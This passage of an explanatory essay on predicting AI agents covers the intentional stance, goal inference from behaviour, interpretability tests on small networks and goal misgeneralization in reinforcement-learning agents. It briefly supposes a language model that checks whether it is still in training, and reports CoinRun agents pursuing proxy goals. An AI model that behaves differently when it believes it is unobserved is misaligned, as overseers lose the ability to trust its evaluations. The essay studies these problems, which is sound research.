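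His main example is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells are either on or off. A cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off. Anyone can use this rule to predict the next state perfectly. Large configurations can work as computers, including one that could play chess. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would cover about 10¹³ cells. An observer who recognised such a configuration as a chess player could guess its next move by looking for a good one, without calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The guess could be wrong, because the chess program might be poor or stray debris might break the machine.

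We know both the chess player's complete mechanism and its goal, and both descriptions are true. But the pattern in its behaviour does not require a matching pattern inside it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them. Dennett thinks the pattern in behaviour is enough for beliefs to be real, and that many small processes could produce it without containing any such structure.

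Two incompatible descriptions of an agent can both predict it well. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs to a woman named Ella and bet on what she will do. Each expects some errors, and both make money. Even if they disagree about whether she will kill herself, the one who is wrong can count this as one of the expected errors. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs she really had. That conclusion is controversial, but it is hard to dispute the more modest point that a good record of predictions doesn't show that a description is the only good one.

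### A walk across a grid

A small example lets us measure how much an observer learns from knowing an agent's goal. A walker starts in the bottom-left cell of a 6-by-6 grid and wants to reach the top-right cell, five steps to the right and five up. It picks one of the shortest routes at random, with equal probability.

An observer who knows nothing about the walker might consider all 36 cells equally likely as its final position. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 36 = 5.2 bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Learning the goal supplies all 5.2 bits. But every shortest route has ten steps, five of them to the right, so there are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 shortest routes. The observer still lacks log₂ 252 = 8.0 bits about which one the walker will take.

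An observer who knows the goal can still infer something about the route. Ten steps in any of four directions make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, or 20 bits, counting those that bump into the edge. Knowing the goal, and that the walker takes a shortest route, removes 12 of those bits and leaves 252 routes. The observer can also predict with 79% probability that the walker will be in one of two central cells after five steps, since 200 of the 252 routes pass through them. Similarly, Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates about 90% of the legal moves. If a player has 40 legal moves on each of 40 turns, that leaves four per turn, but still about 10²⁴ possible sequences.

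Three walkers take the same route on the open grid, moving right along the bottom row and then up the last column.

- The walker with a **fixed habit** makes five moves to the right and then five up, whatever happens.
- The walker with a **lookup table** has one stored direction for every cell: "up" in the last column and "right" everywhere else.
- The walker with a **search procedure** looks at the map before each step, finds the shortest routes to the goal and takes one, preferring right to up when both are equally short.

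"It wants to reach the top-right cell" predicts where all three end up, and even a complete record of their steps would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, we have to disturb them, for example by pushing the walker back one cell after its third step or by putting a wall in the bottom row between the third and fourth columns.

| Walker | Open grid | Pushed back one cell | Wall in the bottom row |
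|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Reaches the goal | Ends one cell to the left of the goal | Ends three cells to the left of the goal |
| Lookup table | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Stays at the wall |
| Search procedure | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |

Two of the three walkers fail, each in a different place, and only someone who knew their mechanisms could have predicted where. An observer who relied on the goal would have had little reason to expect a failure, because the wall blocks only 21 of the 252 shortest routes.

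More tests would not remove the problem completely. Any of the grid's 60 borders between neighbouring cells could have a wall, so there are 2⁶⁰ possible layouts, more than 10¹⁸. A table with an entry for every cell in every layout would pass all the tests that the search procedure passes. The table's size is a good reason to doubt that a real system contains one, but that reason is based on the system's internals rather than its behaviour.

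### Can anyone predict a smarter system?

The walker is unpredictable because it chooses at random. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that intelligence is also a source of unpredictability. He claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals.

His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

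At most, this proves that no unaided person can predict every decision. Many individual decisions may still be easy to predict, such as a forced move in chess. The proof also assumes that predicting a decision requires the intelligence to make it. But someone with a copy of the program could run it on the same input and read off the decision, as long as any random choices came out the same way. This takes patience or a fast computer, but no special intelligence. The prediction would then come from the design stance, which the proof does not cover.

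Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He also notes that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would make but could predict that it would try to win. His result therefore doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's kind of prediction. He also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from his proof, because predicting that a system will stay within safe limits doesn't require predicting its exact actions. All 252 of the walker's routes stay on the grid, so we can predict that the walker will stay there without knowing which route it will choose. For a capable system, though, safe limits may be much harder to establish.

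### Computational irreducibility

A related argument against interpretability uses Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. Ecosystems are often like this, and supporters of the argument say that an advanced AI system interacting with the world is too. If so, mapping the system's circuits in detail will not reveal how it behaves in a new environment, at least not in the time available. Only simple, coarse models might be reliable there, and they will predict only a few things. Supporters cite the Human Brain Project, an expensive European attempt to simulate a brain, which fell far short of its aim.

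The argument seems to rule out too much, since people are at least as complicated as AI systems, and we predict them all the time from their goals, habits and knowledge. Its defenders can accept this and say that they doubt only predictions made from internal data, which aren't guaranteed to hold in an unfamiliar environment. But hardly any science outside fundamental physics offers such a guarantee. Chemists predict new cases well and ecologists predict them badly, so predictability is a matter of degree, and calling a system irreducible obscures how predictable it is. The comparison with brains is also weak, because researchers can read every activation in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, and neuroscientists can do neither with a brain.

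The most important reply is that detailed knowledge can support a coarse prediction. Suppose researchers examine a chess program and find that it searches through possible moves and gives high scores to winning positions. Without running a game, they could predict that it plays well. Likewise, they might find a computation in a language model that checks whether the model is still in training and strongly affects its behaviour. That would be a serious warning even if they couldn't predict the model's next sentence.

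Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, the family of grid systems that includes the Game of Life. They found that some irreducible systems become predictable, and even reducible, when described more coarsely. A simple case is the "glider" in the Game of Life, a five-cell shape that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, we can predict that it will have moved 100 cells after 400 steps without calculating the steps in between.

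Yudkowsky's passenger knows where the car will arrive without knowing how it will get there. Irreducibility can produce the reverse. Someone who knows the single rule that is the Game of Life's whole mechanism may still have no idea what will happen from a random starting position.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's goal. In practice, people often have to infer it from behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for doing this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot infer the goal from behaviour alone without knowing how rational the agent is.

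They describe an agent by two parts. The reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which states what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skills and biases. A pair fits the behaviour if

p(R) = π.

According to the theorem, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, which proves the theorem. Even an observer who knows the whole policy, and can therefore predict every action, cannot rule out any reward function as the agent's goal. Further observation would not help, because it would add nothing to what the observer already knows.

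Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out bad pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into pairs that nobody would accept as an account of what the agent wants, so these pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits. For our walker on the open grid, these pairs include the following.

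- It wants nothing, and its planner always produces these steps.
- It wants only to take each of these steps at the moment when it takes it, and it plans perfectly.
- It wants to avoid each of these steps, and it always picks the worst available action.

Another problem is that two opposite explanations predict the same steps. The sensible one is that the walker wants to reach the far corner and plans well, but the steps would be the same if it wanted to stay away from the corner and planned as badly as possible. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since reversing both the goal and the quality of the planning takes only a short instruction.

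The complexity results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, because a contrived one could make any favoured pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that human biases are detailed, and that long efforts have not found a simple way to separate what people want from their mistakes. The theorem about fit does not depend on either assumption.

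People often agree when they infer each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal and roughly rational behaviour, which they didn't learn from observation alone. Dennett openly makes the same kind of assumption in his intentional stance, where the predictor attributes to the agent the beliefs and desires it ought to have. This principle of interpretation, rather than evidence, rules out the perfectly incompetent walker.

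Looking inside the agent could help researchers choose between descriptions. If they found a stored target cell, changed it and saw the walker go to the new cell, it would be hard to maintain that the walker wants nothing. But this would not rule out the doubly reversed description, because a procedure that minimises the distance to a cell also maximises the negative of that distance, so the choice between descriptions is partly a matter of convention.

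### What observation can rule out

Observers can make some progress in predicting an agent's behaviour if they assume that the agent is rational. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to be best according to an internal model of causes and effects. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where people have observed it, and that the observers can measure what the agent is trying to maximise. They then ask what the agent might do in a different environment.

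Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can observe directly. Two types naturally have a certain blood pressure and three do not. A works for 40% of all patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. Suppose doctors then use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure that only two types had before. The data do not show how the other three types respond to treatment at that blood pressure, and Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the data equally well.

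| | A works for | B works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers cannot tell which model the AI has, so they cannot predict its choice. The data do narrow the possible range of the AI's expected advantage of B over A, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. But the advantage could still be positive or negative, so the AI could choose either treatment.

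When can observers rule out a decision? In the simplest version of the theorem, they compare the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. Let z be the blood pressure that the drug produces. They can rule out A if

P(z and success, under B) > 1 − P(z and failure, under A).

The left side assumes that B fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes, and the right side assumes that A succeeds for all of them. Suppose 95 out of 100 patients already had this blood pressure, and B worked for 76 of them and A for 38. Then B works for at least 76% of all patients and A for at most 43%, so a rational AI will not choose A. Behaviour predicts well here because the new environment is very similar to the old one.

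Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision is left. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possible decisions. But if the agent knows that part of the environment has changed and nobody has specified how, observers can't rule out any decision, however much earlier behaviour they have seen. Observers also can't answer some questions about the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues define an AI as intending to be fair if, in its own model, changing a person's group would not change the outcome, and they prove that any behaviour is compatible with this intention.

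Weakening the assumptions widens the range. In Bellot and colleagues' example, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's model is only approximately accurate. If the AI pursues a substitute for the measured goal and nobody knows how the two are related, the limit falls to −1, at which point the data are uninformative. Knowing the causal structure narrows the range again, and Bellot and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to missing information about the mechanism that produces the agent's decisions.

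### Whether this is a trade-off

The same account of an agent can predict its end state and explain its mechanism. None of these results shows a trade-off between the two, and the walker with the search procedure is a counterexample. Someone who knows its goal, its procedure and its preference for right over up can predict the end cell and all ten steps, with or without the wall. Knowing the mechanism also helps to predict the end state, since someone who knows that the other walker uses a lookup table can tell that it will stop at the wall.

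The two aims compete for effort. Dennett observes that physical predictions are more reliable than design predictions, which are more reliable than intentional ones. But the more reliable methods are harder to apply to other systems and usually require far too much computation. An observer can state the walker's goal in a sentence after watching a few walks. Establishing how a large network pursues a goal could take months, and the answer may not apply to the next network.

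The two levels of description also use different terms. "It wants to reach the far corner" fits all three walkers because it leaves out how they move, so it doesn't mention a table or a search. A list of stored directions doesn't mention a goal. A single description can use both sets of terms, as "it searches for the shortest route to the far corner" does, but its two claims need different evidence. Watching where the walker stops can support the claim about the corner, while testing the claim about the search requires adding walls, pushing the walker or looking inside it.

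## Experiments on small systems whose workings are known

Researchers who explain a large network usually have no right answer to compare their explanation with, so they can't tell how often their tests accept a wrong one. They can find out in very small systems, sometimes by listing every candidate explanation and counting how many pass. In other cases, engineers or physicists already agree on the correct explanation, so researchers can introduce errors into it on purpose and see which tests detect them.

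### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of a network have what they call identifiability, meaning that only one explanation passes the usual tests. They trained small networks on logic functions such as XOR. An explanation must include both the algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. Even for XOR, there are several possible algorithms, such as "at least one input is on, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

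Researchers search for explanations in two ways.

- **Where-then-what.** They look for a circuit first, and then work out what each of its neurons computes.
- **What-then-where.** They start from a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that hold its intermediate values, judging each place by its IIA.

The network in the main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It has only 18 connections, so the researchers could try every circuit. For each circuit that computed XOR perfectly, they listed every way to label its neurons with logic gates that fitted the activations. For the other strategy, they took two algorithms and searched for every location with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

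| What they counted in the XOR network | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpreted circuits in total | 45,543 |
| Algorithms with a perfect location, out of two | 2 |
| Perfect locations for these two algorithms | 159 |

Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, but the tests do reject some candidates. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth and found a perfect location in the network for only four.

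The counts also exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In its first layer, a neuron's activation falls into one of three ranges, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are on. Logic gates have only two values, so an interpreter has to group two of the ranges together. Grouping "zero" with "one" makes the neuron a "not both" gate, and grouping "one" with "two" makes it a "neither" gate. Both readings are correct, but they leave out that the neuron in effect counts how many inputs are on.

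An even smaller difference is that some interpretations label a later neuron as an OR gate, while others label it as a copy of its first input. These labels would disagree only if the first layer registered both that the two inputs were on and that neither was, which never happens in an ordinary run. Grouping the 24 interpretations by the threshold they use for each neuron leaves six groups, so the interpretation is still not unique. The grouping also does not reduce the number of circuits.

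The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect location for one algorithm. The number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more logic functions at once, from one to four, perhaps because learning more functions leaves less spare capacity. The number did not change significantly beyond four functions.

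They also tried a larger network, which tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation must be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the system. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

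How much uniqueness matters probably depends on the use. Someone who only wants to predict an intact XOR network can use any of the 45,543 interpreted circuits, but deleting one circuit to remove a behaviour may not work, because 84 other circuits can produce the same behaviour. The physics comparison slightly understates the problem, because the two versions of mechanics give the same prediction for every experiment, while two circuits in different parts of a network give different predictions about the effect of damaging one of them.

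In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. They also ask whether researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. They think a stricter test would help, one that also requires researchers to show that the parts an explanation leaves out have no effect.

### When an explanation fits only some inputs

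Perfect scores are rare outside such tiny networks. If 70% of swaps succeed, the explanation might be mostly right or completely misleading. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) approaches this problem by letting the explanation vary with the input.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They then used swaps to find how far the sum had progressed at each layer. Up to layer 4, the model stored the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it stored only the total. Between those layers, no informative description fitted completely. Of the descriptions that involved a partial sum, the best was that the model had already added the first two numbers. This is probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can't use the third number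 while it processes the second.

The description that something in the layer determines the total scored 100% at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this description trivial because, although true, it leaves the whole calculation unexplained. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs for which it gives a nontrivial description. A combined hypothesis might be that the model adds the first two numbers first when the first number is 3 or less, adds the last two first when that number is between 4 and 6, and does something unknown otherwise.

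To build such a combination, they test each simple description on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. For each description, they rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed, then add them, best first, to the set of inputs it covers, stopping before the average IIA falls below a chosen level. They assign the largest set to its description, then compare the other descriptions on the remaining inputs.

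A second task gives the clearest figures. The model evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with only 64 possible inputs. When the required IIA was 100%, single descriptions each covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, every single and combined description covered all of the inputs. The same single description of the network can therefore "explain" all of the inputs or at most half of them, depending on the threshold, so the coverage and the threshold are hard to interpret separately.

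Combining descriptions also has a drawback. The procedure assigns an input to a description because its swaps succeeded, which doesn't explain why the model would treat that input differently. If the inputs assigned to a description follow a simple rule, such as "the first number is small", the combination is a hypothesis about the mechanism that researchers can test on new inputs. Otherwise, it may be little more than a list of the cases that worked.

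### Breaking correct explanations on purpose

Some experiments start from a system that people already understand. The best-known forerunner is *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard causal and statistical methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. They could observe every part of it, and its engineers had built it from modules arranged in levels, but the methods failed to recover meaningful high-level properties. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) describe this as a sobering case in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*.

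The chip's designers worked from higher-level descriptions of it, so the failure lay in the methods. Such methods can leave a part's role unclear. If someone cuts a wire in a calculator and the calculator stops adding, the wire might have transmitted the carry digit, or it might only have supplied power.

The 2026 benchmark tests this idea systematically. Méloux and colleagues assembled ten simulated systems, each with an agreed explanation, wrote out by hand how each explanation maps onto its system, and then introduced mismatches. The table shows seven of the systems, and the other three are two models of heat flow and a model of magnetism.

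| System | Low level | Correct explanation | One way they broke the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | States of wires | Two-bit addition | Invert an internal carry and cancel the error later |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | Use OR in place of XOR |
| Gas | 128 particles | Ideal gas law | Raise the density until the law fails |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Make prey breed 1.5 times as fast in the equations |
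| Gene network | Gene activity in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Point to cells that aren't neighbours |
| Transformer | Activations | A program that ranks numbers by size | Reverse the ranking |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors | Its instruction set | Jam one bit of a register at 0 |

A compiler called Tracr translated the ranking program directly into the transformer's weights, without the usual training, so the algorithm is known for certain.

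Méloux and colleagues ran more than thirty metrics on these systems. Only some of the metrics based on interventions reliably separated the correct explanations from the broken ones. The rest did not, including every metric that compares outputs, compares how outputs respond to inputs, or measures what a probe can read from the internal states.

Six further tests on models with a handful of variables show why. In one, the system turns a number x into m = 2x and outputs m + 3. The false explanation is that m = 3x and the output is ⅔m + 3. For x = 6, the system has m = 12 and the explanation has m = 18, but both give 15, so comparing outputs can't expose the error. Swapping in the value of m from a run with x = 9 doesn't expose it either, because the system gets 18, the explanation gets 27, and both output 21. To expose it, we have to set m to the same value in both. With m = 12, the system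 outputs 15 and the explanation predicts 11.

Whether this is a serious error depends on the alignment map. Here the map fixes the units of m in advance, so 3x is wrong. But the activations of a neural network have no natural units, and a researcher who could choose the map freely could make the explanation correct by rescaling m.

In another test, x sets m and m sets the output, but the output also switches on whenever exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is on. According to the explanation being tested, only the route through m affects the output. Researchers can discover the error only by changing a or b.

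Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error (CAE), the average mismatch between system and explanation over randomly chosen interventions, including some on the leftover variables. CAE detected all six errors. When the interventions left out those variables, it missed the backup route and a similar case with a hidden food supply. IIA detected only two of the six.

The low score for IIA may partly reflect how the benchmark implements it. IIA missed the error in an explanation that has x setting the output directly, when in fact x acts through m. An ordinary swap of m should expose this error, because it would change the system's output but not the explanation's prediction. Yet IIA detected an error about a state that no input produces, which ordinary swaps would never reach.

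CAE usually needed about 30 interventions to detect an error, but rare errors took more. In one series of tests on the compiled transformers, the false explanation failed only when the first number in the list was the smallest. This happened less often with longer lists, and the number of interventions needed rose in proportion. The size of the network made no difference. In general, if an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of cases, a tester needs roughly 3/p random trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An error that occurs once in a million cases would take about three million trials.

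The benchmark has some weaknesses. Its designers also designed the winning metric. At most two of the ten systems have any leftover variables, so the case for disturbing those variables rests mainly on the small artificial tests. CAE judges an explanation together with a given map, so it doesn't rule out a map made complicated enough to pass, the problem Sutter and colleagues raised.

### The clock and the pizza

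Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is probably the task that interpretability researchers have studied most closely. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different transformers on it. One had standard attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others, and the other had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. The researchers concluded that the two models had learned different algorithms.

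Both networks place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, just as a person works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. To add angles using coordinates, a network has to multiply the coordinates, which attention can do. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, it computes 10 + 3 as follows.

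1. The number 10 sits at 300° and 3 sits at 90°, so their coordinates are (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. The average of the two points is (0.25, 0.07). This point is inside the circle, 0.26 from the centre, in the direction 15°.
3. Doubling the direction gives 30°, which is the position of 1.
4. Each possible answer gets a score that depends on how close it is to that direction. The answer 1 gets 0.26, and its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.22.

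The doubling works because the midpoint always lies either at half the angle of the answer or directly opposite, and doubling turns both directions into the same one. For a spacing of w degrees, the score of an answer c is

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock's formula is the same without the first factor. A clock would therefore give the right answer the same score for every pair of numbers, while a pizza gives it a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. When they are exactly opposite, a pizza gives every answer a score of zero, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

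A pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained worked with 59 numbers. When they kept only one circle of the pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The clock network got 100% with three.

The scores support the distinction. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in scores for single circles in the pizza network, while the clock formula accounted for 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a decent result for an imperfect network.

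A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a rule for finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar but approximate. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the groups together leave one. On this view, the two networks differ in the way two search programs do when one uses a queue and the other a linked list.

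In a second paper from the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons together in the original clock and pizza networks. In the first layer after attention, both networks had the same flat disc of averaged points, which is characteristic of a pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The two networks still differ somewhere, because Zhong and colleagues measured clearly different patterns in the networks' scores.

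Researchers who could read every weight and knew exactly what the networks computed still disagreed two years later about how the networks computed it. All three papers report that the networks represent numbers as waves or circles with a few different spacings and combine the results. The dispute is about the more detailed account of how the networks get from those circles to the answer.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

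Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by running that part of the network on every possible input, which is easy because 59 numbers form only 3,481 pairs. This check confirms that the step happens but doesn't explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tries to explain it by treating the layer as performing numerical integration.

Researchers who understand a mechanism shouldn't need to try every input to know how well a model performs. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to grade explanations of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. For each explanation, they wrote a verifier, a program that reads the weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A better explanation should let the verifier reach a good guarantee with less computation.

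Suppose the model receives four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and a verifier with no explanation has to run the model on all of them. If the explanation is that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, the verifier can instead check that each number attracts more attention than every smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. It also has to bound the error caused by the attention that still goes to the smaller numbers.

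A shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy, but a shorter proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explanation gives the right answer a lead of 5 points, and ten unexplained parts of the network can each change that lead by 1 point. If all ten reduced it, the lead would disappear, so the verifier can't guarantee the answer. If their effects were in random directions, they would typically change the lead by only about 3 points in total, and the model would usually be right. Gross and colleagues call these unexplained effects "structureless errors" and identify their accumulation as a key obstacle.

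Their experiments gave preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs. They also found that the tightness of the guarantee can indicate how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and because it gives a concrete measure of simplicity, the amount of computation the proof requires. An alignment map that works as a lookup table would presumably do badly by this measure, since the verifier would have to go through the table. Unlike a test on random samples, a proof covers every input, so its guarantee must account for even a one-in-a-million error.

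So far the method has worked only on small transformers with one layer and no multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that do much of the computing in ordinary language models. Gross and colleagues could shorten the part of the proof about copying only a little, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the model from the proofs. They suggest that future work might estimate typical behavior instead of proving worst-case guarantees.

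### What small systems cannot show about large ones

Nobody can repeat the XOR count on a language model. Even with five neurons in each hidden layer instead of three, the network has 40 connections and about a trillion possible subsets of them, and Méloux and colleagues had to restrict their search to the sparser circuits. Their results also don't show whether a language model would have more or fewer explanations. Larger networks had more, but networks with more tasks had fewer, and a language model has vastly more neurons and tasks. Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should demonstrate why, but their argument isn't evidence that it persists.

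Failures on small systems are more informative than successes. If a metric accepts a false explanation of a system with three variables, there is little reason to trust it on a system with billions. But a metric that passes every small test may still fail on a large network. In the benchmark, people who knew the answer wrote the alignment map, but on a large network researchers have to search for it, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible interventions.

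The small systems are also unusually orderly. An engineer designed the processor, and a compiler wrote the weights of the ranking transformer. Training doesn't have to produce anything so orderly. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, even the addition of three numbers didn't divide into clean steps.

Every correct explanation in these experiments uses terms that people had already defined, such as a carry, a pressure or a partial sum, which is how the researchers could tell when an explanation was wrong. There is no agreed account of what any of these systems believes or intends, so the experiments can't show whether CAE, or any other metric, would detect a false claim about an intention.

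## Experiments on agents that pursue goals

Researchers who train a game-playing agent know one thing about its goal from the start, which is the reward they trained it on. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and gradually changes so that it collects more reward. Researchers can compare this reward with the goal an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour and with what they find inside the network.

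### When the coin moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must pass enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising one route, and they learned to reach the coin reliably. An observer who assumed the agents were pursuing the coin would have correctly predicted where they would end up.

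The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but appears to pursue something other than the reward.

An agent that ignores the coin still reaches it quite often, so success rates can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it doesn't show that the agent had partly learned the right goal.

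The descriptions "go to the coin", "go to the wall" and "go right" all predict the same end state in training. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues supported "go right" for the actor, the part of the network that chooses moves. The critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned a different substitute based on location. So even in a small game-playing network, "the agent's goal" can mean two things, depending on whether it refers to the actor or the critic.

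They found similar failures in other games.

- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.
- An agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases).
- An agent earned rewards only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which gained it nothing.

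More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation and kept using location until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large area. However, designers have to suspect which substitute the agent might learn in order to vary the right thing.

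Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, provide some evidence about what was missing inside a CoinRun agent. They let the agent ask an expert for help whenever its choice of action looked uncertain. It asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. They then trained two policies to decide when to call the expert. The policy that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal features called less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mainly near ledges.

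Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a policy may not use all the information its internal state represents. But the suggestion fits the agent's behaviour, and researchers who knew such a fact would have had warning before anyone moved the coin. From the description "it goes right", we can predict the end state in both sets of levels, but we learn almost nothing about how the agent gets over a pit.

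### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's intentional stance. It defines behaviour as goal-directed towards a utility function (a score for each outcome) to the extent that the assumption that the agent is optimising that function predicts the behaviour.

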